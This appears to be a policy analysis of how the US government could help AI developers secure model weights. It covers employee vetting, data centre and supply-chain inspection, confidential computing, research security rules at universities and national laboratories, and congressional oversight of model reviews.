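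For everyone else, the safest legal basis is the employee's written consent. The Privacy Act generally allows an agency to disclose a person's records with that consent. Without it, the agency can tell an employer what is in its files on a citizen or permanent resident only if one of the Act's exceptions applies. The Act doesn't protect foreigners on temporary visas, so an agreement should give them the same terms.

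State law restricts how employers can investigate their staff. California, where most leading developers have their headquarters, requires an employer that commissions an outside investigation to tell the employee, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites testimony from Tom Lyons, of the counter-espionage group 2430, that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they can't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. The article suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access.

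This would protect intelligence sources, but it could be very unfair to an employee who loses a job because of a mistaken file and never learns what was in it. The agreement should at least provide for a second official to review each negative recommendation. It should also specify who makes the final decision:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Access to classified information | The government |
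| A licence to share export-controlled technology with a foreign employee | The government |
| Access to the developer's own weights | The developer, perhaps with government advice |
| Hiring and dismissal | The developer, under employment law |

The licences exist because showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's country. This could affect AI developers because a model might produce controlled information in response to a question. Just Security recommends that developers log what staff ask internal models and what the models answer, and give each employee only as much access as the job requires. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and screening against government lists. Those who test unreleased models for weapons knowledge would need closer checks of their foreign ties, and the few who can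 move model weights would need the most rigorous vetting.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* uses the same principle and describes two ways to vet people at the highest level. A formal government partnership would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. Developers could instead run their own five-tier system, rechecking staff every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. This could start sooner, but developers would still depend on the government for checks against intelligence files.

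### The risk of discrimination by national origin

Federal law bans most employers from discriminating by national origin. A separate law protects citizens, many permanent residents and refugees from discrimination based on citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. NSPM-11 places no hiring requirement on companies, so a developer could not sensibly cite it as a reason to reject foreign applicants.

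A broad ban would also badly damage the industry it was meant to protect. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. When the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company's own foreign employees lost access to them. Even before that, officials had reportedly considered barring foreign staff at American developers from the most advanced models.

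The OpenAI case is a poor argument for such a ban. The accused man's lawyers said he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had been a permanent resident since 2020, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a check limited to people those rules class as foreign would have missed him. A check of current foreign contacts might have found the alleged messages, but only if he had disclosed them or the government already knew about them.

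Just Security prefers this kind of check because nationality alone is a poor guide to loyalty. It cites existing arms-export rules that consider regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents and business ties. This is fairer than judging people by nationality, but it will still affect immigrants more than others because they are more likely to have family and friends abroad. Most of the people flagged will also be innocent. If 5 of a developer's 5,000 employees were disloyal, and vetting caught 4 of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest, only 4 of the 104 people flagged would be disloyal. A flag should therefore lead to an interview or temporary limits on access, not automatic dismissal.

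Some cases will remain difficult. Licence exceptions cover nationals of some partner countries but not Chinese nationals, and each application covers one person, who can't do the controlled work while waiting. The government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals licences for the strictest category of arms-related information. Just Security suggests keeping these employees out of certain weapons tests without barring them from advanced models altogether. This seems much better than losing them to a foreign competitor.

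### Inspecting data centres and their supply chains

Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that data centres have become more attractive targets during geopolitical tension. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), an official draft, reports that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. People must enter often to replace the broken parts, so SL5's rule that staff supervise everyone who enters would be expensive to follow.

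The draft covers threats inside the computing environment, such as one customer breaking out of its share of a machine to reach another's data. A separate project will cover the site, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September. The final version will be voluntary for private companies.

Government inspectors could help most while a data centre is still being designed. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a nearby spy may be able to read, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely address this risk outside classified facilities. Agencies already know how to shield rooms for secret work, and the SL5 Task Force bases its physical requirements on the rules for those rooms. Adding shielding to a finished data centre would be much harder,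 so an agency should offer a design review before construction starts.

Parts can also arrive compromised. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, and recommends that governments map these dependencies before reducing them. National laboratories could dismantle suspicious parts, but nobody can examine every part this way. If an attacker had altered 1 per cent of 10,000 circuit boards, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the attacker had altered only five boards, the chance would be about 14 per cent. Random inspection is good at catching widespread tampering, but to catch an attacker who altered only a few boards, the laboratories would need intelligence about which deliveries to examine.

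### Building on Energy Department land

In July 2025 the Energy Department selected four of its sites for private AI data centres and power projects: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. These sites have ample land, and their staff have long experience of guarding sensitive material. A developer there could also work more easily with nearby laboratory specialists.

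However, a fence around the site does not protect against a compromised chip or a disloyal employee. The lease should specify who guards the building, who may inspect it and what happens to the weights if the government ends the arrangement. The confusion between commercial and nuclear espionage that CSIS warned about could also arise here.

In section 4(b) of NSPM-11, the White House gave officials 90 days to write a separate plan for the government's own computers. The plan is meant to provide national security agencies with enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities and a test range. It could eventually give developers a tested design to copy, but it depends on money from Congress.

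### Joint research on secure hardware

Confidential computing is probably the most promising subject for joint research. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator or intruder may then be able to copy them. With confidential computing, the chip keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. Before the weights' owner releases the key, the chip also sends the owner cryptographic proof of which software it is running.

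RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, though it was not ready for full use in mid-2024. Universities are well placed to look for weaknesses because they can publish their findings, which benefits every developer that uses the same chips. They can also work on formal verification, the mathematical proof that a chip's design follows its specification, which SL5 requires for key components.

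RAND also recommended developing a device that would hold the weights and let only questions in and answers out. Banks use similar sealed hardware to protect encryption keys. A single developer has little reason to pay for the basic research if its rivals can use the results, so the research fits NSPM-11's description of work that companies can't undertake alone.

National laboratories have useful experience because they run some of the world's largest computers for many users at once. They helped NIST write security guidance for scientific supercomputers, which Guo and Tomlinson use as the basis for their work on AI data centres. Laboratory specialists could next try to break into a realistic mock-up of a secure data centre, without endangering a real AI model or interrupting a commercial service. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 Task Force's leader has a team building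 mock SL5 data centres in coordination with developers.

### What defence contractors get from the NSA

NSPM-11 mentions technical support like the help defence contractors receive. The NSA's collaboration centre offers these contractors three main services at no charge. It filters out malicious web addresses and shares threat information that the NSA has not made public. It also finds a contractor's systems that are visible from the internet, scans them for flaws and advises which to fix first. A company generally qualifies if it has a Defense Department contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information.

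The NSA could quickly extend these services to developers because it already runs them for many companies. But the filter and the scans mainly help small suppliers that lack good security teams. They belong to the lower RAND levels, and a large developer should already have equivalents. The intelligence would be more useful to a large developer because no one else sells it.

The filter also reduces privacy, because whoever runs it can see which addresses a company's staff look up. Those lookups could reveal a new business partner or a planned product. A developer that accepts the service should ask how long the government keeps the records and whether it may use them for anything besides defence. A developer could also decline the filter and take only the intelligence.

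### What stronger security costs

SL3 is mostly an extension of good commercial practice, but the higher levels change how people work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers often make progress by discussing each other's problems, which is harder when each person is allowed to know only part of the work. Some would probably leave for a company with fewer rules, taking what they know with them.

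Developers could reduce these costs by limiting who has direct access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to restrict access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. A secure interface is a compromise that lets researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy its weights.

Secure buildings and specialised hardware take years to develop, so a developer that waits for proof of a serious attack will be too late. This favours spending early on measures such as shielding and secure chips, and postponing restrictions that would slow research now. Compulsory rules would also need care. RAND studied seven American compliance regimes and warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out of the market.

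Government help also makes a developer dependent on the government. An agency could stop vetting staff or sharing intelligence during an unrelated dispute, and Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon shows that such disputes happen. A developer should keep a security team that can run the essential defences on its own, and its agreement with the government should give it time to replace any service the government withdraws.

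### Whether security hides a company's conduct

Critics can object that measures against spies also keep out journalists, independent researchers and the public. If a company divides knowledge among small groups, fewer employees can tell when it is doing something dangerous. Those who do notice may be afraid to speak, because the company can call almost any disclosure a security breach.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for what it called "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026). The researchers denied mishandling information and warned that abrupt dismissals were discouraging openness. OpenAI said the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns. As critics point out, outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

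A company can keep its weights secret without hiding how its model behaves. An inspector can test the model, read incident reports and interview staff without copying the weights. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI*, recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation, and set out ways to give outsiders access safely. Confidential computing could also help, by proving to an inspector that the model under test is the one the company uses.

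This reply works well for weights but less well for know-how, because an inspector may have to learn a valuable training method to judge whether it is dangerous. It also depends on the company letting inspectors in. Before an agency helps a developer improve its security, it can require access for independent evaluators and a protected way for employees to report concerns outside the company. These terms should also cover the agency's own part in the work, since a government that shares a company's secrets may share its interest in hiding a failure.

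## Protecting the laboratories and universities themselves

A spy who fails to break into an AI developer's network can try the developer's partners instead. A university that tests an unreleased model, or a laboratory that runs a copy of one, therefore has to be at least as hard to break into as the developer. Most of the rules these institutions must follow are research security rules, which are meant to protect publicly funded research from foreign theft, interference and undisclosed ties. The rules take up staff time and can cause an institution to lose some of its best collaborators.

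### The principle of open research

US policy on protecting research at laboratories and universities still starts from National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires controls on such research, the government must classify it, and each agency should decide whether to do so before awarding a grant. The government may not restrict unclassified fundamental research that it funds, except as statutes provide.

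The directive followed a 1982 study for the National Academy of Sciences. The study found that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open science had contributed little to the loss. Scientists had fought hard for the policy, and a Physics Today editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called it a milestone. The Pentagon later promised to follow the policy in its own research, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

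The exception for statutes has become much more important since 1985. It covers export control laws and the research security rules that Congress has passed in recent years. A university doing entirely unclassified AI research can therefore still face limits on who may take part. The directive also protects only research that people ordinarily publish, so a university that lets a developer veto its papers may lose that protection.

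It is hard to decide before the award whether AI security research should be secret, because a team studying a model's safeguards can't know whether it will find a minor fault or a method that works against every leading model. The directive tells agencies to review grants periodically, which helps, but the grant agreement should also name someone the researchers can call if they find something alarming.

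### The NSA's review of cryptography papers

In the early 1980s the government tried a voluntary alternative to classification, after several disputes with academic cryptographers. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society by letter that a planned symposium might break arms export law. The NSA's director later denied that the agency was behind the letter. The Patent Office then ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. It withdrew the order after protests.

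The next dispute was over grants. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) describes how the NSA objected in 1980 to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, co-inventors of the widely used RSA encryption method. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded both anyway. Adleman's grant required him to hold back any result that might need classifying while officials reviewed it for up to 60 days. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version.

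A group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer then looked for a compromise. It proposed that authors send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would return the paper promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the outcome. The group rejected compulsory review partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary.

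By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It saw a security problem in only two and settled both with the authors. Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent against any restraints. He argued that basic research is hard to separate from knowledge of real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory. The mathematician Susan Landau was also critical, writing in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that mathematicians had been free from restraint "until now". The NSA had its own doubts, because a single major breakthrough could get out while the journal and the agency were still reading it.

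Wallerstein cautioned that cryptography was an unusual field. It had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency, the NSA, that understood the subject thoroughly. AI has far more papers and no equivalent agency. Researchers also now post papers online before journal review, so a review that ran alongside the journal's would often finish after the paper was public. A similar scheme could still work for the few papers that describe attacks on a named developer's model, especially if the researchers already have an agreement with that developer.

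### One AI grant application

Today's rules for universities come mainly from a presidential memorandum and a law. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021, directed agencies to make researchers disclose foreign positions and funding, and to require universities with more than $50 million a year in federal science money to run a research security programme. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 turned several related policies into law, including rules on training and on foreign recruitment.

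Suppose a computer scientist asks the NSF for three years of funding to study how to detect poisoned training data. She has a visiting post in Singapore and a Chinese postdoctoral researcher in her group. She also wants to work with a former student who now teaches at a Chinese university. A developer has offered to lend her an unreleased model.

NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) requires researchers applying for funding, and the other senior members of their teams, to have taken research security training within the 12 months before they apply. They can use a condensed course that the Energy and Defense Departments also accept. This is a small burden. If the course takes an hour, 2,000 researchers at a large university would spend 2,000 hours on it, or about one person's working year.

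She then has to list her appointments and sources of research support. Leaving out the post in Singapore could be a problem, though holding it is not. She also certifies that she doesn't belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment programme". These are schemes linked to countries such as China that pay researchers and may require them to hand over intellectual property or hide the arrangement. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* says other foreign recruitment programmes may be allowed, and advises staff to ask before joining one.

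Universities must keep copies of their researchers' foreign contracts in case the NSF asks for them. Each year, they must also report support worth $50,000 or more from any source associated with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. This includes gifts of equipment time and special access, so free computing from a Chinese cloud company would probably count.

The NSF's scientific reviewers then judge the proposal. If it does well, the agency may check it for security risks using the method in NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024). Staff look for worrying foreign appointments or funding and for ties that the applicant failed to disclose. A team of five or six people then considers whether the research could affect national security. If they are worried, they work with the university to find the least disruptive way to reduce the risk. They might ask the professor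 to limit who can use a dataset.

The NSF first applied TRUST to quantum research and planned to extend it to the other key technologies in the CHIPS and Science Act, which include AI. The professor should therefore expect questions. The SECURE Center, which the University of Washington leads, can help her with them. It provides training, tools and a place for universities to share information, but it doesn't review proposals for the NSF. A companion project at Texas A&M analyses data on foreign interference. The two projects have $67 million over five years, according to UIDP, an association of universities and companies. Mississippi State University's *MSU takes on leadership role in $67M NSF research security effort* (2024) lists AI among the high-risk fields that the university's researchers will examine for the centre. These services matter most to small universities, since large ones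 usually have their own research security offices.

In July 2026 NSF announced in its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* that it would stop senior researchers from using its grants to work with organisations on the government's restricted lists. During the grant, they will also be barred from holding posts at these organisations or taking research money from them. The ban covers the organisations' employees too, and is hardest to apply to former students. The University of Rochester warned its staff that it includes former students who move to a listed organisation. If a former student moves to a listed university, the professor has to drop them from the project.

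The letter gave little guidance on what counts as collaboration. The law firm Steptoe advises universities to take into account joint papers, visiting scholars and data sharing, among other things. The professor can't be sure whether she may answer his questions about a dataset, and a false certification could expose her university to a claim that it defrauded the government. The NSF planned to start the ban and its new grant rules together during fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Applicants should check whether those rules are in force when they apply.

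The postdoctoral researcher can probably do the open part of the work without an export licence, because export rules exclude research that the team is free to publish. But the weights and technical details of the developer's unreleased model are not published research, so the university must find out whether they are controlled and whether he needs a licence to see them. The answer can change quickly, as it did for Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026.

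The simplest solution is to split the project. The whole group could develop its detection method on models that anyone can download, and two or three approved people could then test it on the developer's model in a locked room. This protects the developer, and the drawbacks are moderate. But the postdoctoral researcher would miss the most interesting part of the project and might reasonably look for a job elsewhere.

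If she wins the grant, the professor must certify every year that she has not joined a malign recruitment programme, and she may have to report new foreign ties. She should also check that her foreign students can stay long enough to finish. Under a new visa rule, students who are halfway through a degree may stay until their programme ends only if that is by 14 November 2030, according to AIP's *The Week of July 20, 2026* (2026). Otherwise they must apply for an extension.

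Few of these rules single out AI, which they usually cover as one of several sensitive technologies. The NSF has begun to study threats to AI research specifically, through a $300,000 EAGER grant for a project that will map them at every stage of the research. The results could help universities decide which parts of a project need protection and how to protect them, since theft of a training method and tampering with a dataset call for different defences.

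### Foreign visitors at the national laboratories

The national laboratories have stricter rules because some of them hold nuclear weapons secrets. The Department of Energy order *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (March 2026) covers foreigners who want to visit a site or use its unclassified information, including over the internet. A separate law bars many of them from the weapons laboratories.

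| Person | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Someone with American and another citizenship | The order doesn't apply |
| National of most countries | Approval for up to four years |
| National of a country on the department's sensitive list | Approval for up to two years |
| National of a "country of risk", such as China, who wants access to a restricted technology | An extra review, with the final decision by an under secretary or a deputy |
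| Citizen of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea at a nuclear security laboratory | Barred from non-public areas, with exceptions and waivers |

The ban on citizens of the last four countries took effect on 15 April 2025. PolicyRisk notes that it doesn't apply to US permanent residents. The Energy Secretary can waive it for others after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but only if the visit serves national security and a review has found no undisclosed military or intelligence ties.

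The order also limits what visitors can do inside a laboratory. For example, a Chinese national may not host visitors from other sensitive countries, or directly supervise an employee with a security clearance unless the department grants a waiver. If a laboratory learns something worrying about a visitor, it has 30 days to decide whether to suspend access, and it must consult the department's counterintelligence office before making a final decision. A visitor could copy a great deal in that time, so an agreement with a developer should require the laboratory to cut off access to the model immediately and investigate afterwards.

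The access rules also leave an important gap for AI work. At laboratories that don't work on nuclear weapons, many of the big scientific machines are "user facilities", which outside researchers can apply to use. These users are exempt from the extra review for restricted technologies, though the other access rules still apply. The exemption makes sense for a physicist who needs a beam of X-rays, but some of the laboratories' supercomputers are also user facilities, so an AI developer shouldn't assume that everyone on such a machine has been through the strictest check. The developer needs its own list of approved people or a separate computer.

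These rules slow down ordinary science. In December 2025 Jefferson Lab (2025), a physics laboratory in Virginia, told its researchers that the department had lengthened the vetting period for people from several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. It said the change could affect their collaborations and events. A short AI project could end before a foreign specialist gets permission to join it.

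Some members of Congress still think the rules are too weak. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton cited the department's figures for fiscal 2025 (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits to the laboratories and held about 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs. They also used the laboratories' scientific facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. The senators called these figures evidence of "severe vulnerabilities". The figures indicate how much vetting the laboratories have to do, but one person could appear in several categories, and the senators don't connect any of the figures to a theft.

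The two senators have also sponsored a bill to keep citizens of China and several other countries out of all 17 laboratories. The bill had stalled by June, and the senators blamed Democrats on the committee responsible for it. The Energy Department had objected to a similar earlier proposal, telling AIP that it would have "a significant impact on our national laboratories".

### Partnerships with companies and shared data

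Checks on visitors do not stop an attacker who gets in over the internet through a partner. The government wants the laboratories to share scientific data with companies and universities, including through a proposed computing platform called the American Science Cloud. Jacob Wentz, whose CSIS analysis warned of confusion between commercial and nuclear espionage, argues that each new partner or cloud connection gives hackers another possible way in. He also argues that as the laboratories' own defences improve, hackers have more reason to target the partner with the weakest defences.

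The more partners a programme has, the more likely it is that someone will steal a working account from at least one of them. If each partner independently has a 1 per cent chance of such a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 39 per cent with 50 partners and about 87 per cent with 200. A programme the size of the Genesis Mission, with its hundreds of projects, should therefore assume that an intruder will sometimes get in, and limit what any single account can reach.

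Wentz gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China that has used compromised cloud accounts and stolen keys (the codes that let one program connect to another) to take sensitive data. He doesn't cite a case in which hackers reached a nuclear laboratory through an AI company, so his argument is about what could happen. He also sees benefits in the partnerships. For example, AI running on laboratory computers could help detect intrusions or find problems in the nuclear stockpile before they become serious.

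He proposes that Congress renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. He also proposes that the government treat leading AI developers as critical infrastructure, which would give them more threat intelligence and help after an attack, and that the Science Cloud check the identity of everyone who joins and keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

The last proposal would do the most to protect the laboratories directly, but identity checks alone wouldn't have stopped Silk Typhoon, because an attacker using a stolen key appears to be its owner. The platform should also replace keys often, limit how much each account can download, and alert someone to unusual behaviour. Keeping sensitive data inside the platform is a stronger protection because it works even after a break-in. But outside scientists would have to submit queries and wait for results, which makes the platform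 less useful to them.

### Cases of theft and undisclosed ties

Some thefts from research institutions are confirmed. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple who worked at a children's hospital research institute in Ohio, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets about a medical technique and profiting from them through a company in China. Each received more than two years in prison. Both had worked at the institute for about ten years, so a check on new visitors would not have caught them.

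Other cases involve lying about foreign ties or failing to disclose them. Turab Lookman, a physicist at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in 2020 to lying to a counterintelligence officer about his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme. He received probation and a fine, and prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets. In August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million over civil allegations that it failed to disclose employees' Chinese affiliations on NASA and NSF projects, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026). An undisclosed job is a good reason to look more closely, because an honest researcher has less to hide, but it is not evidence of theft.

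In August 2026, the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their links with 130 Chinese, Russian and Iranian institutions on its "Section 1286" list, and with groups connected to rebranded Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture. The 30 universities included MIT, Johns Hopkins and the University of California, Berkeley, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions*. Those that didn't comply risked losing future federal research money. The American Council on Education complained that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026).

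Congress has also barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research done in collaboration with listed institutions or their employees, unless an official waives the rule for national security reasons. The rule applies to every university, not just the 30. A professor whose AI project has Pentagon money therefore needs to check where her co-authors work even before the NSF's ban begins.

In October the Pentagon announced that the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", fewer than three per university on average. Some were precautionary and involved institutions not on the list. The Pentagon did not report any theft or say how many of the links had exposed sensitive research, so the total measures how universities reacted to the audits more than the danger they faced.

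The audit flagged varied links at Virginia Tech, including a joint degree programme with Xidian University and recent joint papers with Shandong University. The university decided to end the degree programme after the current academic year instead of in 2029, and it is unclear what this means for the students already enrolled. The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026) reports that the university traced the papers to earlier work and said that active collaboration had ended in 2019. Papers can come out years after the work, so an auditor who searches publications for foreign co-authors will find some partnerships that no longer exist.

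### The China Initiative and its effect on scientists

The China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, was the most ambitious attempt to prosecute such cases. It increasingly charged academics with hiding ties to China instead. Some of these prosecutions succeeded. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his links to a Chinese recruitment programme. Others failed, including the case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, which prosecutors dropped in January 2022 after a year.

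The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said that he had found no racial bias in the prosecutors' decisions but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias.

Two surveys tried to measure the effect on scientists. In 2021, Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona worked with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, to survey 1,949 scientists at 83 American universities. About 42 per cent of the scientists of Chinese descent felt that the government profiled them by race, compared with about 9 per cent of the others. Half of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear that the government was watching them, compared with about 12 per cent of the others.

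A second survey, *Caught in the crossfire*, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, covered 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They responded between December 2021 and March 2022, around the end of the initiative. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country. Of those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. This last result should worry anyone planning a security programme, because it suggests that some qualified people would refuse to take part.

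Scientists who were upset about the investigations may have been more willing to answer either survey, and the second reached many of its respondents through the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned on the issue. The second survey also had no comparison group, so the first, which included a comparison with other scientists, is better evidence that the fear was unevenly spread. Violence against Asian Americans during the pandemic may explain some of the fear in the second survey. Respondents who thought about leaving did not necessarily leave. Neither survey could measure how many thefts the initiative deterred.

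### The case for tighter rules

Supporters of tighter rules argue that the government can't judge each collaboration reliably. Lee and Cotton point out that Chinese law requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services on demand. An honest scientist can still come under pressure, perhaps through relatives in China, and a check of his past behaviour wouldn't reveal that in advance.

Theft of ideas is also hard to detect, so the small number of proven cases could mean that it is rare or that investigators miss most of it. If the losses are large and mostly undetected, it makes sense to restrict access to valuable work before anyone has proof of theft.

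A ban based on a list of institutions also has practical advantages. A university can look up a name more easily than it can assess someone's intentions, and every applicant gets the same answer. The ban targets employers rather than ethnicity, so an American scientist of Chinese descent can keep working as before. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has urged all the science agencies to adopt a common policy. A Senate bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would impose a ban across the government. The NSF concluded that measures to reduce the risk were not enough for projects involving listed organisations.

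### The case for openness

Defenders of open research reply that the country would lose more by excluding people than by taking some risk. The NSF itself made this argument in 2024. It cited a 2019 report in which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found that foreign-born researchers were essential to America's lead in science. AI depends on foreign-born researchers more than most fields do.

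Information also flows to the United States. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist, told China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, that Chinese researchers lead the world in many aspects of making and studying the quantum materials he works on, and that losing contact with them would harm his research. The newspaper has an interest in publishing such quotations, but his point that researchers need to discuss the details of an experiment with the people who did it applies in any field.

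Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities accepts that some oversight is reasonable but wants officials to assess the risk of each collaboration. *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators* (Brainard, 2026) quotes his worry that agencies now care more about "who you publish with than what science you are actually publishing". Lists also tend to grow. In July 2026 the Pentagon added prominent civilian universities to its list, and in October a Republican lawmaker asked it to add 58 more schools and 62 laboratories. The Straits Times' *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* reports that several of them work on AI.

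A ban on joint work also protects less when the results are public, because a Chinese laboratory can read the professor's paper on poisoned data whether or not her former student helped to write it. Collaboration gives the laboratory earlier access, unpublished methods and the practical know-how that papers leave out. These can be valuable, but when the research is on defending AI systems, the United States may benefit if other countries learn to do it well too.

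The two sides disagree mostly about unclassified work that has some military or commercial value. Each side's case is weaker at the extremes. Few advocates of openness want a foreign visitor to have unsupervised access to a developer's model weights, and banning discussion of a published method would achieve almost nothing. Institutions should ask what each person on an AI security project could take away that won't be in the finished paper. Strict vetting is worth the delay and the lost collaborators if that person could take model weights, secret test questions or details of an unrepaired flaw. It usually isn't worth them if all the person would gain is a few months' head start on a defensive technique, although the law may forbid the collaboration anyway.

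## Overseeing a programme and judging whether it works

Vetting, classified tests and confidential agreements help keep spies out of a security programme, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it works. Signed agreements and completed evaluations are poor evidence of success, because an agency can accumulate both without making any model harder to steal or misuse. Better questions are who outside the agency could discover a mistake and whether they would be free to report it.

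### What the public and Congress can find out

Executive Order 14409 doesn't require an unclassified report to Congress on the government's model reviews. It also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) adds that nobody can use freedom of information requests to get the benchmark or the results. By contrast, Hickok writes, courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually review the records of other product safety decisions.

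As Hickok says, the order creates no new oversight, but it leaves existing oversight in place. The GAO can still audit the agencies involved, although intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits, and the congressional intelligence committees can demand classified briefings. The Freedom of Information Act also still applies, though it exempts properly classified material. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued under that act to obtain the framework for model reviews, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

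The argument for secrecy, which Hickok acknowledges, is that a public benchmark would help attackers work out which methods the government can detect. According to Semafor's commentary, there is also little to reveal yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. That seems like a reason to publish more, because if passing a review means so little, hospitals and banks that use the model should know.

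The Office of the Director of National Intelligence already publishes yearly figures on secret work, including how many foreign targets the government monitors under one of its main surveillance powers, without naming them. A similar report on model reviews could show how many models were assessed, how long a review typically took and how many serious findings developers fixed. There are so few leading developers that even a total could reveal which company had a problem, so the agencies might have to delay publishing the figures by a year.

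Congress will probably demand more information once Democrats take control of both chambers in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats' planned oversight covers AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a single AI panel to protect their own committees' powers. A programme with several lead agencies could therefore face several committees, each seeing only part of it.

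A new executive order could make it harder for those committees to get answers from research institutions. Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on 20 November 2026, requires federal contractors to tell the White House and their agency about any congressional request about their government work, and to withhold any communications that officials decide are protected by executive privilege. A contractor that disobeys could lose its contracts or be unable to win new ones, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026).

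The order appears to cover the companies, universities and non-profits that run national laboratories and FFRDCs, because they are contractors. If a committee asks a laboratory whether a developer ignored the laboratory's test results, the White House may therefore see the question first and limit the answer. A university with only a grant may fall outside the order.

The administration argues that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if it might reach Congress. This concern is reasonable for unrepaired software flaws, but Congress has long handled classified information. In FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, calls the order "clearly unconstitutional" and points out that whistleblower law doesn't protect a contractor that loses its work for answering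 Congress. Until the courts decide, an agency that wants credible oversight should promise regular reports to Congress when it sets up the programme, so that the committees don't have to rely on a laboratory risking its work to answer them.

### Who checks the NSA's judgement

In an October 2026 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu argued that Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director too much power over covered frontier models. The director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch an error. An error would either let a dangerous model skip the early review or subject a harmless one to it.

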